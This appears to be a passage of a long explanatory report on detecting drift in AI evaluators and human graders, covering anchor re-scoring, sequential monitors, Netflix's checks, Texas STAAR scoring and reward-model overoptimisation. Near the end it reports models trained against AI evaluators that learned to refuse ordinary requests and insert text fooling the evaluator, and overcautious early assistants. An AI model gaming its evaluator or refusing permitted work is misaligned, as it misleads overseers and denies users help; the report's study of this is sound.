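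| January's drafts, marked in June | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| June's drafts, marked in June | 86% | 78% | 8 points |

The top two rows cover the same drafts, so only the evaluator and the graders can have changed. The evaluator has become 3 points more lenient and the graders 1 point stricter, which adds 4 points to the gap. The bottom two rows have the same evaluator and graders but different drafts, so the other 2 points come from new kinds of cases. The evaluator is the largest cause, and going back to January's version should remove about half of the growth in the gap.

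This sum is right only if the evaluator and the graders each changed as much on June's drafts as on January's. Suppose the new version became lenient mainly about travel insurance, which the company did not sell in January. The old drafts would then understate the evaluator's drift, and the company would wrongly blame the rest on the new cases. If it still has the January version, it can check by marking June's drafts with it. If the old version accepts only 81% of them, the update added 5 points on current work, not 3, and the new cases added nothing by themselves. The company cannot run the same check on its graders, because it cannot restore the standard they applied in January.

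Sampling error also makes the split less certain. If each sample has 300 drafts, and the evaluator and the graders disagree on about 14% of them, the margin of error on the 2 points attributed to new cases is about 6 points. Cutting it to 2 points would take roughly 2,600 drafts in each sample. The change in the evaluator is easier to measure because the evaluator marks the same drafts twice. If 15 of the 300 went from rejected to accepted and 6 went the other way, the margin on its 3-point change is just under 3 points. With 300 drafts, the company can say that the evaluator has probably become more lenient, but not whether the graders or the cases have changed.

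### Watching the evaluator continuously

Re-scoring anchors takes no new human work, so the company can do it every morning. But frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%.

Li designed a method that anyone can check as often as they like without raising the chance of a false alarm above a set limit. It also tries to tell a changed evaluator from a worse product:

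1. Before monitoring starts, people grade a set of anchors, 200 in the main experiments. The evaluator scores them too, and the average gap between its scores and the human grades becomes the baseline.
2. For every five items of live work, the evaluator re-scores one anchor, drawn at random.
3. After each anchor, the software updates a running bet that the evaluator has changed.
4. A separate monitor watches for a drop in the quality of the live work. A cheap AI model scores every item, and the evaluator scores about 30% of them.
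5. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor, the verdict is that the evaluator changed. Li calls this allowance the guard window.

The bet in step 3 starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. For a bet that the evaluator has become more lenient, each anchor changes the money like this:

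new money = old money × (1 + stake × D / 2).

D is the evaluator's score minus the human grade, both on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the baseline gap. The software sets the stake using only earlier results. If the evaluator has not changed, gains and losses balance on average. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 100 to at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. With five criteria, each with one bet on leniency and one on harshness, ten bets run at once, so the chance that any of them ever gives a false alarm is at most 10%.

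If every anchor came out 0.2 above the baseline and the stake were 2, the money would grow by 20% with each anchor. It would pass 100 after 26 anchors, or 130 live items. It would take longer if the changes were smaller or noisier.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 items in which something changed at item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the evaluator, which raised the average score on most criteria by up to 0.07. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after 500 to 550 items, which is less than a day's work at the company. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each kind of text.

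Li also ran an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level after every re-scored anchor, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

Li also tested a stricter evaluator, made by telling the same model to mark more harshly. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly identified the evaluator as having drifted in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also become worse. In that case the method reports only the evaluator's drift, on the grounds that nobody can trust the evaluator's scores of the product until people have checked the evaluator again.

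Using too few anchors can produce a definite but wrong diagnosis. In a test with an artificial drop in scores, the small anchor set reacted so slowly that the product monitor raised its alarm well before the anchors did. As a result, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers in which only the evaluator had changed. With 200 anchors and more frequent re-scoring, it never made this error.

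The method also missed 17 of 60 real declines in the chatbot answers. Because it pools all topics, it may overlook an evaluator that has changed on only one, such as insurance. The success with the new Gemini version looks better than it is, because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient evaluator could not have set it off.

A bigger problem for the company is that the product monitor relies on the AI evaluator's scores being correct. If the evaluator accepts invented insurance exclusions, neither alarm sounds, and only a new sample marked by people would reveal the mistake.

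### What kind of change the anchors reveal

Zhang and Yang match each kind of change in an evaluator to a remedy. If all the scores have moved up or down but the items have kept their order, a company can recalibrate, for example by moving the pass mark. If items have changed places, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new order, and the company has to score the items again. If nearly all the scores have bunched at one value, the company should not use the new version of the evaluator.

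The paper proposes using about 200 scorings of anchors to find out what has drifted, before a new version of the evaluator judges anything important. The rule's diagnoses matched the changes observed in two later pairs of hosted models.

Rankings can change a lot even when the average score changes only modestly. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, but it replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of that turnover is noise, since the same version does not score a proposal identically twice.

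Anchors can also exaggerate a change. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, it looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchors, half of which Zhang and Yang had selected as sound or flawed. On 220 ordinary proposals, the difference was only 0.11 and could have been zero. An anchor set with extra bad drafts is therefore useful for detecting a possible change, but the company should estimate the 3 points in its calculation from a random sample of January's work.

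### Weekly human samples at Netflix

Netflix tests its AI evaluator on fresh work every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. During trials it produced hundreds of thousands a week. The evaluator checks each explanation and sends faulty ones back with a reason, and the system drops any that still fail after three revisions.

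Each week, people mark about 300 explanations. The sample has fixed shares of explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed. It gives extra weight to newer titles, where Netflix expects drift to appear first. At least three people mark each explanation, and the majority decides.

The evaluator's pass mark depends on the raters' scores. Netflix measures the evaluator and each rater against the majority, and the evaluator must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Suppose three raters catch 88%, 86% and 84% of the bad explanations. Their average is 86% and the standard deviation is 2 points, so the evaluator needs at least 82%. If they caught 90%, 80% and 70% in a harder week, the evaluator would need only 60%.

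Kong and colleagues intend the requirement to drop when people also find the cases hard, so that the evaluator does not fail on them. But it would drop in the same way if the raters became careless or stopped applying the same criteria. A company that copies the rule should add a fixed minimum.

The evaluator met the requirement in every weekly sample of a five-week trial, both for new titles and the whole sample. The alarm and the re-tuning it triggers have therefore never run on the live service, and Kong and colleagues say they cannot tell how the system would handle changes over a year or more.

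The raters also found problems that hardly affected the agreement figures. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Others met every required criterion and still read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the evaluator follow. The stored grades still reflect the old guidelines, so a company that does this also has to re-grade its anchors.

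A lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt can come from a fault in the model that writes them or from a stricter evaluator. Re-scoring a set of anchors would show which it was. One of their diagnostic rules treats the fall as a fault in the model, not as evaluator drift, so it needs more caution.

### Recalibrating for new cases

Once a company knows that new cases caused the drift, it can rewrite the evaluator's prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues tested how well this works on German and English conversations between shoppers and chatbots, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. An evaluator scored 500 conversation turns in sequence. After turn 214, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly. At six scheduled points, software revised the prompt using the human scores collected so far.

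The next table shows two of the methods on sequences that began with low-scoring turns, with GPT-5.4-nano as the evaluator. Each cell gives the average error in points on the five-point scale, then how it compares with leaving the original prompt unchanged.

| Method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the scoring criteria | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.66 (12% higher) | 0.69 (11% lower) | 0.52 (25% lower) |
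| Rewrite the instructions, then choose new examples | 0.41 (51% lower) | 0.49 (21% lower) | 0.51 (26% lower) | 0.51 (27% lower) |

The rewritten criteria did best while the mix of cases stayed the same, but after the mix changed they did worse than the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the criteria had become too specialised in the earlier cases, although the experiment does not prove it. For both models tested and every method kept for this experiment, revision eventually beat the original prompt again, but for most methods the lead was smaller than before.

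Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose worked better than following the schedule. When the software revised the prompt after the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4, the overall error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 for rewritten criteria and from 0.59 to 0.49 for rewritten instructions alone.

In these experiments, the software received a human score immediately after every turn. The company has 300 marks for 20,000 drafts, so even if its graders worked steadily through the month, it would have 20 marks only after about 1,300 drafts.

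### When the right answer changes

All of this assumes that the stored human grades are correct, but the correct grade can change too. Machine-learning researchers distinguish two situations. In the first, label shift, the shares of good and bad items change, but each kind looks the same as before. For example, the company's assistant might make its usual mistakes twice as often. The correction formula for the AI's pass rate can account for this change.

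In concept drift, the correct label for the same item changes. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a draft promising 30 days that was right in January is wrong by June. No formula based on January's grades can correct for that. Standard drift has the same effect, but the graders cause it rather than a new policy. When today's graders re-grade January's drafts, they should have January's policies in front of them. Otherwise the company will mistake a policy change for a change in its graders.

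Researchers have had to relabel some well-known machine learning datasets. ImageNet, a photograph collection used as a standard test of image recognition since about 2010, gives each picture one label, even if it shows several objects. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues collected new human labels for its validation pictures and allowed more than one per picture. Recent systems had improved much less when scored against the new labels than against the old ones. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Both projects show that a fixed set of human labels can mislead people for years, but they are not evidence that people's standards had changed, because the problems they found were mainly mistakes and an awkward labelling rule.

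Standards can also change during a single grading session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed developers grading AI outputs and found that they kept revising their criteria, a pattern it calls criteria drift. *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes those criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to the outputs people have seen.

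For example, the company's graders might at first check only that drafts are accurate and polite. After 40 drafts, they notice that several correct ones don't give the answer until the fourth paragraph, and start rejecting them. The first 40 marks therefore follow a looser standard than the rest. Teachers do much the same when they update a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes are common.

*Who Validates the Validators?* warns that any change to the system producing the outputs, such as a new model, can also change the criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs. New cases can therefore cause the human standard to drift, which is another reason to treat the split of the six-point gap as approximate.

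*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions and asks whether people's standards had changed or whether they were only responding to the particular outputs they saw. The company could find out by having the graders mark ten of the first drafts again at the end, without telling them. If the graders reject drafts they accepted earlier, their standard has probably changed. If they give the same marks, the later drafts were probably different from the earlier ones.

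To prevent criteria drift in a baseline, the graders can work through a practice batch and agree on the written criteria before starting the real sample. If someone finds a new criterion halfway through, they should either save it for the next baseline or regrade the whole sample.

### Re-marking old exam answers

Exam organisations have long had people re-mark old work, a practice they call trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that a test may use the same written question on two occasions. The second group of markers also scores a set of answers from the first occasion, so the organisation can see whether they are stricter or more lenient than the first group. The set is often balanced instead of random.

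*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines how the choice of answers affects the result. Even graders with a constant standard do not mark every draft the same way twice. Suppose they would now reject 3% of the drafts they once accepted and accept 27% of those they once rejected. In a random sample with 90% accepted, these changes cancel out and the graders accept 90% again. In a balanced set of 50 accepted and 50 rejected drafts, they would now accept 62, and the company could easily conclude that they had become far more lenient. The number rises because some of the original rejections were flukes, and a balanced set contains too many of them. Weighting the two halves back to 90% and 10% gives the right answer: 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%.

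Trained exam markers may not drift much overall. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 study of a large testing programme. On English essays, markers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others over time. The total effect on a student's result was less than 1 point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is paid to score exams, so it has an interest in this finding. Customer-service staff who grade drafts a few times a year have less training and supervision than exam markers and could well drift more.

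### Whether graders lose the skill to check

Graders can also keep the same standard but become worse at spotting faults, especially if AI now does most of the checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. Doctors used the system for some examinations but not others, and the study looked only at those done without it.

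*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

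Other explanations are possible. Zhou points out that the patients differed before and after, that the paper did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Another expert quoted there mentions major changes to the endoscopy department during the study. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

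A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
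| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results changed reliably from before AI use to after it. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss remains possible. The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it on some days while still using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although growing experience could have hidden a loss.

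The company's graders are more like the Polish doctors, because they would mark a baseline unaided while AI does most of the other checking. They may lose skill, and the company can measure whether they do. Each baseline includes 20 planted bad drafts, so six baselines give 120 results, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the rate falls, a manager can show the graders the faults they missed. Graders who agree that a draft should have failed overlooked something, while those who defend it are probably applying a different standard.

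Practice without AI may also help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends that hospitals schedule regular work without AI and separately track doctors' results with and without it.

### How an anchor set wears out

Anchors become less useful each time they influence the evaluator they are supposed to test. Ordinary good practice can cause this. *RubricCraft* describes an earlier method, ALLURE, that compares an evaluator with human-labelled data and adds the cases the evaluator got badly wrong to its prompt as examples. Netflix adds its weekly sample to its tuning data. Cases used in either way are no longer suitable as anchors.

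The anchor drafts, and perhaps their grades, may also end up in the training data of a later version of the model if the provider trains on customers' requests or the company publishes its test set. Zhang and Yang checked for this by testing whether their models could identify the research proposals they were scoring. They caution that recognising a proposal does not prove that it was in the training data.

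Leaked anchors hide drift. In the earlier example, an update made the evaluator accept seven or eight more of the 50 bad anchors. If 20 of the 50 had leaked and the evaluator still marked those as it did before the update, it would accept only four or five more, and staff might dismiss the change as noise.

To detect a leak, the company can seal a second set of drafts from the same month, graded by the same people. Suppose the evaluator agrees with the stored grades on 97% of 200 working anchors but only 91% of 200 sealed drafts. The margin of error on that 6-point difference is under 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should stop relying on the working set. The company has now used the sealed set once and will eventually need to replace it too.

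Anchors also go out of date even if they never leak, because policies and standards change. Li recommends re-labelling them periodically against the current standard. The company could replace a fifth of the set each quarter with newly graded drafts and have the evaluator score the outgoing and incoming drafts on the same day. Any difference between the two groups' results would then come from the drafts, not from a change in the evaluator. The outgoing drafts can go into the grading prompt as examples, since nobody will use them to test the evaluator again.

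## A gate in operation: machine scoring of student writing

Texas has used something close to a gate since December 2023. An automated engine scores most written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which students take every year from third grade. Texas uses the scores to grade schools and districts from A to F. After repeated failing grades, the state can close a school or replace a district's elected board.

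Texas turned to scoring software after a 2023 redesign gave its tests six to seven times as many written questions. The engine predicts the score a person would give, so it needs a human baseline as much as a chatbot would, although officials stress that it is not generative AI like ChatGPT and does not learn from one answer to the next. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine first learned from about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. The Texas Education Agency also tried the method on answers from spring 2023 and reviewed the results before using the engine on live tests.

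The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the basic procedure, and the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how it worked on that spring's reading tests:

1. The engine scores every answer written in English. Under fixed rules, it gives zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the passage.
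2. About 10% of the remaining answers go to people at random. They do not see the engine's score.
3. People also score answers with unfamiliar vocabulary or unusual scores, and those in the lowest tenth for the engine's confidence.
4. Whenever a person has scored an answer, that score counts.
5. A few days after testing ends, the engine's supplier, Cambium Assessment, retrains it on newly scored answers from the random sample. The new version then re-scores everything.

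The yearly retraining helps with case drift, since students may start to write for the engine. Brownsville's school district has added automated scoring tools to its test preparation, and an Austin English teacher has used AI to score a practice essay for the same purpose.

People gave the final score to 28% of the 9.7 million reading answers in spring 2024. Only the randomly selected answers among these, about 930,000, can serve as a baseline. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87% of the time in the random sample but about 73% in the low-confidence group. Pooling the two would make the engine look worse than it was.

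The baseline's random sample also left out every essay that the fixed rules scored zero, which was about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those in third grade. Most may well have deserved a zero, but nobody can measure how often the rules are wrong without sampling those essays. The company with 20,000 drafts would make the same mistake if it automatically rejected drafts under 20 words and left them out of its baseline.

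### The pass mark and the pause

The agency's 2023 rules require the engine to agree with people as often as people agree with each other, but the limits applied in 2024 are looser. On short answers, the engine's exact agreement with people may be up to 5.25 points below agreement between two people. The other limits are the testing industry's, described earlier. The limit on average scores applies to all answers. On short answers, the engine's weighted kappa is compared with the kappa between two people, but on essays it only has to meet the fixed minimum.

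Each essay score that students receive is the sum of two graders' marks, so there is no second human score to compare it with. Getting one would require a second pair of graders.

The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) reports that the agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and re-scores all affected answers if the engine does not "sufficiently replicate human scoring". Neither the 2023 rules nor the 2024 report mentions a pause or specifies whether missing one of the limits would cause one. Cambium routinely reprogrammed the engine for every question in 2024, so reprogramming is not a sign of failure.

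One tenth-grade question shows why the missing details matter. Two people agreed on its score 84.1% of the time, so the engine needed an agreement rate of at least 78.85%.

| Answers checked | Engine matched people | Compared with two people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,919 answers kept out of the retraining | 77.0% | 7.1 points lower |
| The whole random sample of 45,037 | 79.5% | 4.6 points lower |
| Boys in the random sample | 78.6% | 5.5 points lower |
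| Students still learning English in the random sample | 77.8% | 5.8 points lower |

The engine missed the limit on the answers it had not seen, and for two groups of students in the larger sample. The report still concludes that every question met the criteria, because it relies on the whole random sample of 45,037 answers. Cambium had used about 11,000 of these to build the engine, so it would normally do better on them. If the engine matched people's scores on more than about 81.5% of the 11,000, it fell below the limit on the rest.

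The shortfall on the 1,919 answers is also more worrying than it looks, because Cambium had received mainly answers on which two graders agreed, and these should have been easier to score. During live testing, Cambium relied on provisional figures from Pearson, which supplied the human scores, and in those figures the engine appeared to do well on every question. A gate therefore needs a deciding sample that is named in advance and kept out of training. It should also have a rule for an evaluator that passes overall but fails for one group.

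Human scores also arrived slowly. When Cambium retrained the engine, it could use only 29% of the random sample for short answers, 17% for essays overall, and 6% for the tenth-grade essay. The report lists faster human scoring as an improvement to consider.

The 2024 report records no pause. As of July 2026, the Texas Education Agency listed engine studies for spring 2023 and spring 2024 but none for later years, so outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether the engine passed in 2025 or whether a pause has ever occurred. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries about monitoring AI over time because "People stop checking."

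Texas can repair its scoring engine but has no obvious way to manage a whole season without it, so a pause would probably delay results rather than shift the scoring to people. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many graders and cost $15–20 million more a year.

### The dispute over zeros

Complaints began with the engine's first live tests in December 2023, when more students received zeros. The agency pointed out that the redesigned tests allowed zeros for incoherent answers as well as blank ones, and that most students who test in December are retaking an exam they did badly on. The explanation about retakes did not fit the Lewisville district, where some students take the test for the first time in December and zeros also rose sharply. The scorer, the criteria and the tests had all changed since the previous December, so it was impossible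 to tell from the rise in zeros which change was responsible.

The spring 2024 sample is better evidence. In all eight grades, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on the same essays. In fifth grade, it gave zero to 38% of essays and people gave zero to 47%. Generally harsh scoring by the engine is therefore unlikely to explain the zeros that spring, although the comparison leaves out essays that the fixed rules had already given zero.

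### Why 13,300 raised scores are not an error rate

Schools and parents can ask for a person to re-score an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, of which the engine had originally given 58% and people 42%.

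The 21% obtained by dividing 13,300 by 64,489 is not the engine's error rate, because schools choose which answers to send and have good reason to choose those likely to go up. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains that each request costs $50 unless the score changes, and the agency never lowers a score. If the engine scored an answer too high, nobody will complain, so the rescoring will not reveal the error.

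Ordinary disagreement between markers also raises many scores when only increases count. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the graders gave the same score for ideas on about 54% of essays. When they differed, the graders' score was higher about as often as it was lower. If the state had picked essays at random, had people re-score them and kept only the increases, about 23% would have gained points for ideas alone. The 2026 requests also included short answers, on which markers agree more often, so the share of scores that rose in 2026 is not directly comparable with that 23%. But a fifth of scores going up is not enough to show that something is wrong with the engine.

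The split between 58% and 42% doesn't settle the matter either. The engine scores nearly three quarters of all answers, so its share of the raised scores is smaller than its share of the scoring. But people score the borderline answers, which are harder to agree on, and the split doesn't show how many of the requests concerned each kind of marker.

Defenders of the engine also have a misleading figure. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), San Angelo LIVE!'s reprint of Menchaca's article, reports that scores changed for fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers. Using that percentage to defend the engine assumes that every answer nobody re-scored was scored correctly.

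A Texas appeals court recognised part of the problem in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring engine. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show that a person's score differs from the engine's, but not necessarily which score is right.

The requests can still show where to look. In 2025, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted. In Dallas, they rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and nearly 40% of the Dallas cases rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. A result this lopsided is a good reason to draw a new random sample of third-grade answers, even though teachers who read their students' essays carefully might find such cases when they are rare. A gate could treat such a result as a change trigger.

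Even uncommon errors can matter a great deal to individual students. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests submitted for re-scoring, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically re-scored essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, so families no longer have to risk $50 in these cases. However, the agency does not automatically re-score essays by students who have just reached a level, so the re-scored essays are not a fair sample of the engine's work.

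Another correction in 2026 did not involve the engine. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students received extra credit. The Texas Tribune explains that the credit was for "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, word or phrase. Content experts re-scored these answers in an annual review, and the engine scores only longer ones. The 27,200 students therefore should not be added to the 13,300 raised scores as evidence against the engine.

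### What a random blind re-grade would show

Texas already has most of what it needs to settle the dispute. Every answer in the random sample has a score from the engine and one from a person who had not seen the engine's score. The state could draw 2,000 of these answers, give them to experienced graders who see neither score, and count how often the engine's score was closer to the new one and how often the first person's was. It would record new scores that were lower than the originals as well as those that were higher.

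Suppose the engine is closer on 300 answers, the first human grader is closer on 320, and the two tie on the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the engine would have done about as well as a person. If the grader is closer on 420 and the engine on 200, the engine is clearly worse. The direction of its errors would show whether it is too harsh, too generous or inconsistent.

The state would need separate samples for third grade and for any group of students it is concerned about, because 2,000 answers spread over eight grades would leave only about 250 per grade. It should also add essays that received an automatic zero, which the existing sample lacks. Even without the extra grading, if the state published the 2025 and 2026 results from the random sample, the public would learn more about the engine than it does from the rescoring requests.

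### Marks that bunch in the middle

An evaluator can match the human average and still score the best and worst work unfairly. A 2026 Cambridge-led study of 761 university essays found that AI models pulled marks towards the middle.

Suppose lecturers give three essays 45, 60 and 75, and an AI evaluator gives them 52, 60 and 68. Both sets of marks average 60, and they correlate perfectly. But if a first-class mark starts at 70, the best essay no longer gets one. A gate that tests only the average and the correlation would pass this evaluator. A better gate would also check what share of the lecturers' first-class essays get a first-class mark from the AI, and do the same for fails.

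Stretching the AI's marks would fix this example because the AI still ranks the essays correctly. It may work less well in practice, because a model can also give marks near the middle when it fails to distinguish excellent essays from the rest. Stretching those marks would exaggerate its mistakes.

The Texas engine bunched its marks slightly on some questions. In sixth grade, people gave an average of 2.57 out of 6 for ideas and the engine gave 2.52, well within the limit. But people gave zero to 33% of the essays and full marks to 15%, while the engine gave zero to 27% and full marks to 12%. In seventh and tenth grade, the engine's scores were slightly more spread out than the human ones, so a company cannot assume that an evaluator will always bunch its marks.

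### Teachers and AI choosing between essays

No More Marking, a British company that assesses school writing, uses comparative judgement instead of marks. A judge chooses the better of two pieces of writing, and software turns many such choices into a scale. Schools can combine teachers' choices with choices made by AI.

A common formula for building the scale is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

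where a and b are the positions of the two essays on the scale. If A is 1 unit higher, a judge should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 units higher, about 88%. The software finds the positions that best fit all the choices.

An AI judge has to choose one of the two essays, so it cannot default to a middling mark, but it can still be biased. If it always prefers the longer essay, long essays will rise up the scale, and a large number of AI choices can outweigh those of a few teachers.

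The teachers' choices can test the AI only if the software first builds a scale from the AI's choices alone. Suppose a school has 200 essays and 2,000 comparisons, of which teachers made 200 on randomly drawn pairs. If the AI-only scale predicts 160 of the teachers' choices, agreement is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Testing the combined scale instead would make agreement look too high, because the teachers' choices would have helped to build it.

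Whether 80% is good enough depends on how often two teachers choose the same essay, so two teachers need to judge some of the pairs. It also depends on how the software pairs essays, because even excellent judges will disagree more often if it mostly pairs essays of similar quality.

Comparing essays from a single year cannot show whether the whole year group has improved or got worse. The school has to mix in essays from earlier years to see that, much as exam organisations re-mark old answers.

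## When the AI evaluator also trains the model

A language model that trains on an evaluator's scores can adapt to them within days, faster than students can learn to write for a scoring engine from lessons and past results.

Suppose the company uses its evaluator to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several drafts for each question, the evaluator scores them, and software adjusts the assistant so that it writes more drafts like the high-scoring ones. The evaluator is often a reward model, an AI trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The assistant learns to write whatever the evaluator scores highly, including answers it scored highly by mistake.

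An evaluator mistake that is rare in a baseline can become common after training. Suppose 1 draft in 100 apologises warmly and then invents a policy, and the evaluator gives such drafts its highest score. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of them, so the evaluator could still pass. If the company then has the assistant write 100 drafts for each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so about 63% of the kept drafts will have it. The evaluator scores each draft as it did before, but the mix of drafts has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalization gap, because the evaluator learned from one set of answers and now judges another.

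Anthropic had this problem with a reward model trained on real human choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early models that recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Cautious answers to sensitive questions had scored highly, and training had made the models much too cautious.

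### High agreement before training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an evaluator's agreement before training predicts the result. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 in place of people. They trained smaller evaluators to imitate its scores, then used those evaluators to train three language models. The largest evaluator that scored without reasoning first agreed with the large model at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, or 0.90 when the large model also supplied scoring criteria for each request. Most of the models trained with evaluators that didn't reason first eventually got the top score from them, but all got poor scores from the large model, and using larger evaluators only delayed the decline.

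Small differences in agreement did not explain which evaluators worked. Two evaluators that reasoned before scoring, both built from the same 4-billion-parameter model, had agreement of 0.86 and 0.85. Models trained with the first got high scores from the large model, but models trained with the second did not. The first evaluator had also learned from the large model's written reasoning.

Even the apparent success was false, as the researchers found when they read over 100 answers from one of the successful models. It was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the evaluator into approving the refusal. The large model kept approving these refusals after several changes to its instructions. In a separate creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the refusing model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second AI evaluator is therefore a weak substitute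 for a human check, since anyone reading a few of the answers would have seen the problem.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls as a model trains against an imperfect evaluator. They used a large reward model in place of people because enough human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

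They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point. For each answer the trained model writes, one divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. Two identical models have a KL divergence of 0. If the starting model gave an answer 2% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log(1 / 0.02), or about 3.9.

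Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the true reward, here the large reward model's score in standard deviations above the starting model's average. For best-of-n selection, where the starting model writes n answers and the evaluator picks one,

R = d(a − b d).

For reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b log d).

The constant a measures how much true reward the model gains per unit of distance early on, and b measures how strongly the evaluator's mistakes reduce that gain as distance grows. Researchers have to estimate both from data, and the values differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

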